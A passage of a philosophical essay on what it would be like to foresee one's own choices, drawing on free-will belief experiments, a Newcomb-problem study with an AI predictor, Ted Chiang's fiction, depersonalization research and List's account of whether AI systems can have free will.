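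Genschow's results give this criticism some support, since texts against free will also slightly increased belief in fate, by 0.13 standard deviations. A student who reasons like the sick man who doesn't call a doctor won't see much point in pressing the space bar. If participants in some of the experiments reasoned this way, those experiments measured the effects of misunderstanding determinism rather than the effects of believing in it.

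Researchers have also compared people who already differ in how strongly they believe in free will. *Implications of the TASI taxonomy for understanding inconsistent effects* cites studies in which stronger believers had more confidence in their abilities and persevered more. These studies avoid the weakness of relying on a short text to change beliefs, but they can't show whether the belief comes before the confidence and perseverance. Someone who has kept most of her resolutions may find it easier to believe that she is free.

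Even a perfect experiment of this kind wouldn't settle the question about foreknowledge. Crick's passage is about everyone, so readers don't learn from it what they themselves will do. The signer has that knowledge about herself and may have no opinion about free will.

### Jill and the neuroscientists

In 2014, Eddy Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter studied whether people think that being predictable makes someone less free. Their participants read about neuroscientists who can predict everyone's decisions with complete accuracy from brain activity that occurs before the person is aware of deciding. In the story, the neuroscientists correctly predict that a woman called Jill will vote for a candidate called Green. The great majority of participants still said that Jill had free will. The researchers concluded that most people see no conflict between free will and perfect prediction,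 though they allowed that some participants might not have absorbed the details of the story.

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, checked whether they had. In their first experiment, which used the same story, 94 percent said that Jill's choice was free. When the neuroscientists instead altered her brain to make her vote for someone else, nobody did. So people see a large difference between predicting a choice and controlling it. Rose and colleagues then asked what Jill could have done in the story. Of those who had called her free after the prediction:

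- 69 percent said that she could have voted for another candidate after the predictive brain activity had occurred.
- 81 percent said that she could have done so when she became aware that she was going to vote for Green.
- 84 percent said that at that point she could have changed her mind.

Sixty percent agreed with all three. According to Rose and colleagues, these people misread the story, altering it to fit their existing belief that nothing fixes human choices in advance. If so, their answers don't show that they would call Jill free if they fully accepted that someone could predict her perfectly.

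This criticism is only partly convincing, because it depends on what the participants meant by "could". The prediction implies that Jill won't change her mind, but it doesn't obviously imply that she is unable to, a distinction Hunt also relied on in his reply to Kapitan. A participant may have meant only that Jill would have voted differently if she had wanted to, which is compatible with everything in the story.

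A later experiment is harder to explain in this way. In its story, the neuroscientists predict which hand Jill will use to press a button. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement that someone with exactly the same brain activity could still decide to use the other hand. The average was 5.23 when the neuroscientists predicted Jill's choice and 3.12 when they manipulated it. Wanting to use the other hand would presumably involve different brain activity, so those who agreed probably thought that the brain activity left the choice open. People were also less likely to say that Jill could have chosen differently when the choice was trivial. In an earlier experiment with the same button story, only 24 percent of those who called Jill free said that she could have used the other hand after the predictive activity had occurred, compared with 69 percent in the story about her vote.

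Some people may therefore feel untroubled by perfect prediction because they don't really believe in it. The signer can't take comfort in such disbelief if she is certain that she will sign. These participants were also all judging Jill from the outside, and none had to make a choice that they thought someone had already predicted.

### A scanner that reads or steers

Jay Olson and his colleagues came closer to this in 2016. They told 60 people that a brain scanner could read and influence their thoughts. The scanner was fake, and the experimenters used magic tricks to make it seem to work. Participants lay inside it and thought of arbitrary numbers. In one task the machine appeared to guess their numbers, and in the other it appeared to make them choose particular numbers. Participants reported less control over their choices, and took longer to choose, when they thought the machine was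 influencing them. A second study had the same result. Some participants described an unknown source directing them towards certain numbers. This resembles thought insertion, a symptom of psychosis in which people experience thoughts as coming from someone else.

Here, unlike in most research on free will, people reported how it felt to choose, and their reports differed depending on what they believed had caused their choice. This counts against Bayne's suggestion that such beliefs might leave the experience of acting unchanged. It fits Wegner's idea that people feel less responsible for an action when they see another possible cause. However, participants may have partly reported what they thought the experimenters expected, since people who have just been told that a machine is controlling their thoughts can guess what the next question is about.

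People rated their control lower when the machine seemed to influence their choice than when it merely seemed to read their minds and know what they had chosen. Because the comparison was between these two tasks, it can't show whether having one's mind read also reduces the feeling of control. For the signer, the result suggests that a good deal depends on how she understands the forecast. If she thinks the oracle is reporting what she will decide, she is more like the people whose minds the machine seemed to read. If she suspects that it is making her sign, she has reason to feel less in control.

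### One box or two

The largest of these studies of prediction uses a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) turned it into a game played for money. The player may take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Before she chooses, an AI system predicts what she will do. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the system predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. She doesn't know the prediction, and her choice can't change what is in Box B.

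| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

The case for taking both boxes is that she gets a dollar more whatever the AI predicted. The case for taking only Box B is that a good predictor will probably have foreseen her choice, so Box B probably contains $3 if she takes it alone and nothing if she takes both. Philosophers call the first argument causal reasoning and the second evidential reasoning, because in the second her choice serves as evidence of what is already in the box. With these amounts, evidential reasoning favors taking Box B alone only if she thinks the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

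In the first of four studies, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had decided what was in the box. In the second, with 601 people, 45 percent took only Box B with an AI, 42 percent when they had first chatted with it, and 15.3 percent with a random generator. The chatbot asked people about their spending and their attitude to luck, then told them it knew what they would do next, without saying what. The chat made no detectable difference. Although the AI wasn't really predicting anything, the odds of taking one box over both studies (the number who did divided by the number who didn't) were 3.39 times as high with an AI as with a random device.

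Naito and Shirado attribute this to a shift towards evidential reasoning, but that explains only part of it. In the second study, people facing the AI expected it, on average, to be right about 62 or 63 percent of the time. At 62 percent, one box is worth $1.86 on evidential reasoning and two boxes are worth $2.14, so the average participant should have taken both boxes on either evidential or causal reasoning. Those who took one box also did not think the AI was significantly more accurate than those who took two did.

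Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how much they expected to do what they had anticipated. They couldn't measure this for each person because everyone chose only once, so they estimated it from the choices it was supposed to explain. The estimate is therefore partly a name for whatever made the two groups differ.

Judging by their own explanations, some people were instead trying to be counterpredictive agents, though they had to guess the prediction they were defying. One thought that the AI would classify him as someone who avoids risks, so he tried to do the opposite of what it predicted. Others said much the same. Some people reasoned evidentially. One wrote that he had to "suppress my desire for security" and commit himself to Box B. Several of those who took both boxes said that the AI hadn't influenced them at all.

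People's beliefs about free will and determinism had no association with how many boxes they took. Someone can feel bound by a prediction without being a determinist, and a convinced determinist may take both boxes. Research on texts against free will therefore can't replace research on prediction. People who took one box tended to know more about AI and to be more willing to take risks.

Predictions by human experts have this effect too. In the third study, 303 people read about imaginary decisions, including one much like the signer's. In that story, you have interviewed with a company that makes offers only to candidates it predicts won't interview elsewhere. Its decision about you is final, but you haven't heard it yet, and you are deciding whether to accept an interview with another company. Accepting can't change the first company's decision, but some people declined. Across three stories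 of this type, people gave up the extra benefit in 10.6 percent of cases when nobody had made a prediction, 26.7 percent when an AI had, and 36.6 percent when a human expert had.

Naito and Shirado say their participants narrowed the range of futures they considered, and suggest that people's experience of agency may come to reflect the prediction they expect as well as their own intentions. They didn't test either claim directly. They recorded which boxes participants took, how accurate participants thought the predictor was and which choice participants considered more rational, but not whether participants felt in control or felt that both options were open.

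In the studies where people chose only once, nobody saw the prediction before choosing. Like the signer while MacKay's envelope is still sealed, they knew that a prediction existed but not what it was. They inferred the likely prediction from what they might do, whereas someone with foreknowledge would infer what she will do from the prediction.

In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. For half of them, it always predicted that they would take one box, and for the other half, that they would take two. Those in the first group could have earned an extra dollar in every round by taking both boxes, but they didn't become more likely to do so. In the second group, the proportion who took only Box B fell to 30.6 percent by the final round. Although the AI's predictions never changed, their accuracy across the two groups therefore rose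 from 50.7 to 59.2 percent.

Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ordinary learning may be enough to explain it, because Box B was empty every time in the second group, and anyone who took it alone got nothing. It is more surprising that nearly a third of that group still went against the prediction and took Box B alone in the fifth round, about twice the proportion among people who had played once against a random generator. By then the group had seen the same prediction four times and could easily guess the next one, so they came closer than anyone else in these four studies to choosing with a forecast of their own choice in front of them.

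## Living with foreknowledge without dissociating

The players in that last study had a few dollars at stake, and the AI stopped predicting them after five rounds. Nobody has yet lived for years with reliable forecasts of her own important choices, so the most detailed accounts of what that would be like come from fiction. Two stories by the American writer Ted Chiang suggest rival hypotheses, though they aren't evidence for either. One is that such knowledge would leave people unable to act, and the other is that they would willingly do what they knew they were going to do.

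### Two stories

In Chiang's short story *What's Expected of Us* (2005), millions of people have bought a Predictor, a small device with a button and a green light that flashes one second before anyone presses the button. If a player tries to press without waiting for the flash, the flash still comes first, and if she waits for it while intending not to press, it never comes. Over the following weeks, some players decide that their choices don't matter and stop making any. A third of all players end up in hospital because they won't feed themselves. The worst affected have akinetic mutism, in which a patient can move but has no motivation to. Doctors point out that the patients were no freer last month, when they were living normally, but the patients reply that now they know it.

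The Predictor doesn't show that the patients' choices make no difference. A player who is determined not to press sees no flash, and one who presses has always seen one, so the light depends on what she decides. Like the sick man who won't call a doctor, the patients have inferred "this will happen whatever I do" from "this will happen". Chiang's narrator thinks they are right, and can only advise readers to pretend that they have free will. A bad argument can disable people as thoroughly as a sound one, so the story could still be psychologically accurate.

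Louise, the linguist who narrates Chiang's *Story of Your Life* (1998), learns the written language of visiting aliens, the heptapods, and through it comes to remember the rest of her life the way she remembers her past. She knows that she will have a daughter, that she and the girl's father will separate, and that her daughter will die at twenty-five. In a shop she notices a wooden salad bowl that will one day fall on the girl and cut her forehead, and she takes it off the shelf and buys it. This feels to her like an instinct she is right to follow, not something she is forced to do. At the end of the story, the man who will be the girl's father asks whether she wants to make a baby, and she says yes.

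Louise considers the counterpredictive agent by imagining a woman who reads in a "Book of Ages" that she will bet $100 on a certain horse, and who resolves not to bet. Louise suggests that knowing the future might change the woman and make her feel obliged to do what she has read, although most people would conclude that no such book could exist or that nobody could be allowed to read it. She compares the heptapods' conversations to a wedding, where all the guests know what the minister will say, but the couple aren't married until he says it. Her daughter will likewise want to hear a bedtime story although she already knows how it goes.

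Louise does feel some detachment, though. When she translates for an army colonel, she has known her own lines for some time and watches him deliver his on cue, and she compares this to performing in a play. A person with depersonalization might use the same comparison, but Louise treats it as a private joke. Her foreknowledge also mainly affects her memory. She still experiences one moment after another, except for occasional glimpses of her whole life at once.

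Besides ending differently, the two stories give their characters different kinds of foreknowledge. The players learn only that they will make a trivial movement, not why, and they learn it from a machine they are trying to beat. Louise learns what she will do, what she will feel and why, and she wants much of it.

### Feeling like an automaton

Psychiatrists diagnose depersonalization-derealization disorder when someone repeatedly feels detached from herself or feels that her surroundings are unreal, and this distresses her or disrupts her life. She must also know that these feelings don't reflect reality. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, estimates that about 2 percent of people have the disorder at some point, and that around half of all adults have had at least one brief episode of such feelings. Severe stress, panic and drugs such as cannabis can trigger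 them. The Cambridge Depersonalization Scale, a standard questionnaire, includes a question about feeling like a robot, not in charge of one's own movements.

Someone who says yes can usually still make breakfast, explain why she is making it, and stop when the phone rings. Unlike a patient with an anarchic hand, she acts on her reasons as much as anyone does and doesn't believe that something else is moving her. She also differs from Chiang's patients, who have lost the motivation to act but not the feeling that they are the ones acting.

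Most of what we know about agency in depersonalization comes from sufferers' reports. Laboratory studies have produced more evidence about emotion. In 2002 Mauricio Sierra and his colleagues found that patients' skin responded less to unpleasant pictures than other people's did, which fits their common complaint of feeling numb. If numbness is a large part of the condition, foreknowledge might cause depersonalization by taking away hope and suspense rather than by making the signer doubt that she chooses, though nobody has tested this.

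### Weakened belief and alienation from oneself

Seto and Hicks (2016), in *Disassociating the Agent From the Self*, asked whether people who believe less in free will also feel that they know themselves less well. They used personal experience to change participants' beliefs because they thought it would be more effective than a passage like Crick's. Participants chose three of ten statements about free will (Seto, 2026, *Belief in Free Will*). Half the participants described how each statement was true in their own experience, and the other half described how each was false.

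In two studies, some participants argued against free will using examples from their own lives. In one, they reported more self-alienation, the feeling of being out of touch with who one really is, and less awareness of their true selves. In the other, they reported feeling less authentic while making moral decisions. In a 2021 study that used the same method, people whose belief in free will had been weakened also felt they had less time left to pursue three goals they had named.

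To show that a statement about their freedom was false, participants had to recall times when circumstances had got the better of them. Unlike reading Crick, this might make people feel less like themselves whatever they think about free will. And because the studies compared only high belief with low belief, the difference may have come partly from the high-belief group, who had just recalled acting freely. Seto suggests that differences in method may explain the failed replications of earlier findings, since many of the older texts attacked free will and promoted determinism at the same time. She may be right, but that wouldn't replace an independent replication of her own results.

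Feeling out of touch with one's true self also differs from feeling that one's hand moves by itself. Someone may say that she hardly knows who she is any more without doubting that she is choosing her lunch.

### People who lost the feeling

Some meditators lose the feeling of acting, and not all of them are distressed by it. In a study published in 2017, Jared Lindahl, Willoughby Britton and their colleagues interviewed 60 Western Buddhists about difficult or unexpected experiences connected with meditation. In a 2019 article, Lindahl and Britton sorted meditators' reported changes in the sense of self into six kinds, including a loss of the sense of agency. These changes could be brief or lasting, and welcome or distressing. Some people found daily life easier than before, while others could barely function.

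People who welcomed such changes often understood them differently from people who suffered from them. Some took them for insights that Buddhist teaching had led them to expect, while others feared that they were going mad. These interpretations may have affected how distressing the changes were, but they may also have followed from the experience, since someone who can no longer do her job has good reason to think she is ill. The researchers had looked for people whose meditation had led to difficulties, so the interviews can't show how often a loss of agency turns out well. They do show that a person can lose the feeling that she is the one acting and not be distressed by it.

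The psychologist Susan Blackmore says she stopped believing in free will, and in a short 2005 essay she reported that the feeling of having it took many years to fade. She wrote that decisions now simply happen, with no sense that anyone is making them, and that she lives happily and tries to live morally. People tell her she must be deluding herself, and nobody else can check her account. She has also practised Zen for decades, so her experience may come from meditation rather than from giving up the belief alone.

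The philosopher Derk Pereboom gives a calmer account of life without free will in *Living without Free Will* (2001), though it is more argument than report. He denies that people have the kind of freedom that would make them deserve blame. He thinks giving up belief in that freedom would leave most of what makes life meaningful untouched and might make people less angry with one another. On his view, people could still deliberate, provided they believed that deliberating had an effect and weren't already certain what they would do. This reassures sceptics about free will, who know no more about their next choice than anyone else, but not the signer, who already has the certainty Pereboom rules out.

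### Becoming one's own spectator

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. When he comes near the gaming table, he relies on his resolution to hold him back and finds that it can't. It is only something he did yesterday, and unless he makes it again now, nothing prevents him from playing. Sartre calls the gambler's feeling anguish.

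In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran discusses a gambler who has resolved to quit. The gambler can ask how strong his resolution is and answer from his record, as a friend might. He can also ask whether to gamble and answer by thinking about his debts. If he asks only the first question, he treats his resolution as a force inside him and waits to see whether it will hold. Moran finds a similar estrangement in a patient who accepts her analyst's evidence that she feels betrayed, but can't find the feeling when she thinks about what happened to her, and so knows about it only as she would know about someone else's.

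By Moran's standard, the signer would be estranged if she knew she was going to sign but couldn't reach the same answer by thinking about the job. Certainty alone wouldn't estrange her. If she reads the terms and finds that she wants the job, her own reasoning and the forecast give the same answer, and the forecast becomes something like a friend's correct guess.

Foreknowledge is harder to live with when the evidence about what someone will do conflicts with what they have decided to do, as it does for a gambler who has resolved to quit but has a bad record. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić defends people who believe they will keep a difficult resolution despite evidence to the contrary, as long as keeping it is up to them and they have good reason to. Treating their own failure as merely likely, like rain, would be what Sartre called bad faith. This may help the gambler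 if his record is only discouraging. But if he reads in an infallible book that he will play tonight, he can't believe that he won't while he trusts the book. And if he takes Marušić's advice too readily, he may not bother to avoid the casino on his way home.

Richard Holton asked in 2013 whether resignation is ever the right response. He agrees that determinism doesn't justify it, but he finds a parallel argument from predictability plausible, which is that if we can know what will happen, there may be no point in trying to influence it. He avoids this conclusion by denying that the future is knowable in this way, and the example of the counterpredictive agent gives some support for that denial.

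This doesn't help someone who already has the knowledge. A better answer for her is that resignation makes sense for some things she might foresee but not for others. If the signer knew that her old employer would soon go bankrupt, she could reasonably be resigned to that, because it doesn't depend on anything she does. Resignation doesn't make sense for her signature, because it won't be on the page unless she puts it there.

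### What might keep her whole

These accounts suggest four conditions under which a person could foresee her own act without feeling like a spectator of it:

- Her own reasons are among the causes that make the forecast true, and she knows this.
- She knows what she will do by intending to do it, and not only from evidence.
- The forecast would have been different if her reasons had been different.
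- She approves of the act.

**Her reasons are among the causes.** For the signer to keep her sense of control, the causes of her action have to include considerations she would herself give weight to. Suppose a brain scan shows that she will refuse on Friday because she will have a panic attack outside the office, whatever she thinks of the job. She would probably spend the week dreading Friday and checking herself for symptoms, as she might watch the sky for a storm. Now suppose the scan shows that she will sign because she likes the terms, but the scientists tell her only that she will sign. She may feel that something settled the matter without her, even though her reasons lead her to sign in the usual way. Telling her why she will sign could remove that feeling. It wouldn't help an alcoholic to learn that his craving will make him drink, because he doesn't count the craving as a reason.

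A person can know what she will do by intending to do it. Soteriou argues in *Determining the Future* that someone who only predicts her action is in a position to wait for it. Someone who decides also assumes that she will act, and plans accordingly, but she regards this as an assumption she has to make true. She imposed it on herself and may drop it without new evidence by changing her mind. She also has to remember to act. If an oracle has said that she will sign a document on Friday, and she has decided to sign it, she sets her alarm on Thursday night and looks for her passport. If she trusts the oracle but hasn't decided, she may feel like a passenger, as if the signing will happen without her doing anything.

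Soteriou adds that a prediction doesn't become a decision just because it makes itself true. In an example he takes from Velleman, a doctor tells a patient, in front of a nurse, that the nurse will now take him to the operating theatre, and the nurse does so because of the announcement. Once the two have left, though, the doctor can't simply stop expecting them to arrive, whereas he could drop a plan of his own at any time.

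A person doesn't need to meet this condition in small matters. The mother who knows from experience that she will give her son money hasn't decided to, but she needn't feel estranged from her generosity. The signer can also meet the condition late, if she hears the forecast on Monday and makes up her mind on Wednesday. Or she can stop meeting it, as the gambler does when he sees his resolution as only something from yesterday.

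**The forecast depends on her reasons.** Louise knows that the salad bowl will hurt her daughter, which is a reason not to buy it, but she buys it anyway. She says that she would never act contrary to the future she knows, so what she foresees apparently doesn't depend on whether she has reasons against it. Perhaps one stitch is worth accepting for the life that comes with it. But we can easily imagine another mother in that shop watching in horror as her own hand reaches for the bowl. Louise comes close to this in a recurring dream, in which her daughter slips from a cliff and falls past her while she can't move.

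Something similar could happen to the signer if the company halved the salary on Thursday. If she still trusted Monday's forecast, she would expect to do something that no longer made sense to her. She might stop trusting it, invent a reason to sign anyway, or feel that Friday's signature would be somebody else's.

Suppose a woman knows of a forecast that she will sign a document on Friday. Without her knowledge, someone has put a device in her brain that would make her sign if she began to decide against it. She decides to sign, and the device never switches on. Her signature didn't depend on her decision in the way she supposed, but she felt nothing unusual because she didn't know this. How she feels must therefore depend on what she believes about the connection between her reasons and the forecast, whether or not she is right.

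**The signer approves of the act.** If the signer foresees that she will take the quicker offer and regret it, she is likely to feel ashamed or frightened rather than detached. The smoker who gives in shows that people can feel in control without approving of what they do. But someone who foresaw twenty years of acts they disapproved of might well start to disown their future self.

Approval can also come about in the wrong way. Louise says that the heptapods' motives coincide with history's purposes, and that hers increasingly seem to as well. If learning the language gave her these motives along with the memories, her consent to what will happen is worth less than it appears, like that of a prisoner who has come to love his cell. It would help to know whether she would have accepted the same life before she learned the language.

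A person can meet all four conditions and still feel detached. The woman with depersonalization who makes breakfast has her own reasons for making it, intends to make it, would stop if those reasons changed and sees nothing wrong with doing so, but she still feels like a robot. Meeting the conditions could at most remove one cause of detachment, the belief that one's choices have nothing to do with one's actions.

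Olson's fake-scanner experiment is indirect evidence that people's beliefs about what causes their choices matter, but the experimenters never told anyone that the machine was tracking their reasons. The closest evidence on approval is that coercion weakens intentional binding, but nobody in those studies had a forecast. No one has tested the other two conditions. Experiments in which the participant's finger is moved passively, like the comparator model, concern control of a movement over a fraction of a second, not a choice foreseen days ahead. Researchers could start by giving people apparently reliable forecasts of their choices, adding the reasons for half the participants, and asking everyone whether acting felt more like choosing or like watching.

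### Minds unlike ours

The signer foresees one act but doesn't know most of the rest of her life. Soteriou considers what would happen as a person learned more about her future. He uses Huw Price's distinction between options, which a deliberator sees herself as choosing among, and fixtures, which she sees as the rest of her future. The more she learns, the more of her future she comes to see as fixed, and it seems she might eventually run out of options.

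Soteriou doubts that this can happen to anyone who makes decisions. Finding out about the future is itself an action, and a person doing it has to decide what to look into next and which questions to reopen. Even if she became convinced that only one future was possible, she would still have to settle the parts she didn't know about. He compares her to a time traveller on her way to the past. The traveller may think there is only one past and study it to improve her plans, but she still has to decide what to do when she arrives.

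Both replies rely on gaps in what the agent knows. A mind that foresaw everything, including every question it would ever ask, would have no such gaps, so these replies don't show that it could see any of its acts as still up to it. Soteriou also points out that someone who thinks she knows she will keep to a decision can still see changing her mind as possible, because if she did change it, she would turn out not to have known. That reasoning applies to knowledge that rests on the decision, but not to a record that can't be wrong.

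Perhaps a mind without gaps in its foreknowledge would need something other than decisions. Louise calls the heptapods neither free nor bound. They may know what they will do by intending it without having formed the intention, as Alston suggested of God. But the difference between waiting for an act and remembering to do it makes sense only for a mind that experiences events in order, and Louise never fully sees things as the heptapods do.

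Artificial minds raise the problem in a different form, because someone could build them to meet the conditions. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) argues that a system has free will if the best explanation of its behavior treats it as an agent that has goals and beliefs, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does. By control he means that the system wouldn't have acted as it did without the relevant goal or belief, and that with it, the system would have done the same in similar circumstances. A chess computer doesn't qualify, since we can explain its moves just as well without mentioning choice.

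This standard allows for foreknowledge. List never orders alcohol in restaurants, and his friends can predict this because they know what he likes, but the choice is still his. He also thinks that a system running on a deterministic algorithm can have real alternatives. The exact state of its circuits may allow only one next step, but the beliefs and goals we use to explain its choices are compatible with several. Many philosophers would require more than this for freedom, but control by its own reasons may be enough to keep the system from dissociating.

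Engineers could check whether a forecast depends on reasons more easily in such a system than in a person. They could change one goal in a copy, run the forecast again and see whether the result changed. The system's approval of the forecast would mean very little, because a designer could make the system want whatever was forecast.

None of this would show whether the system had a feeling of control to lose. List distinguishes free will from both consciousness and the experience of free will. In his view, a system could choose and control its actions without experiencing anything. Foreknowledge couldn't depersonalize such a system, though it might still disrupt how the system chose, as in the five-and-ten problem. List also allows for the reverse, a passive subject that has experiences but never chooses or controls anything. A person with depersonalization only seems to herself to be such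 a subject.
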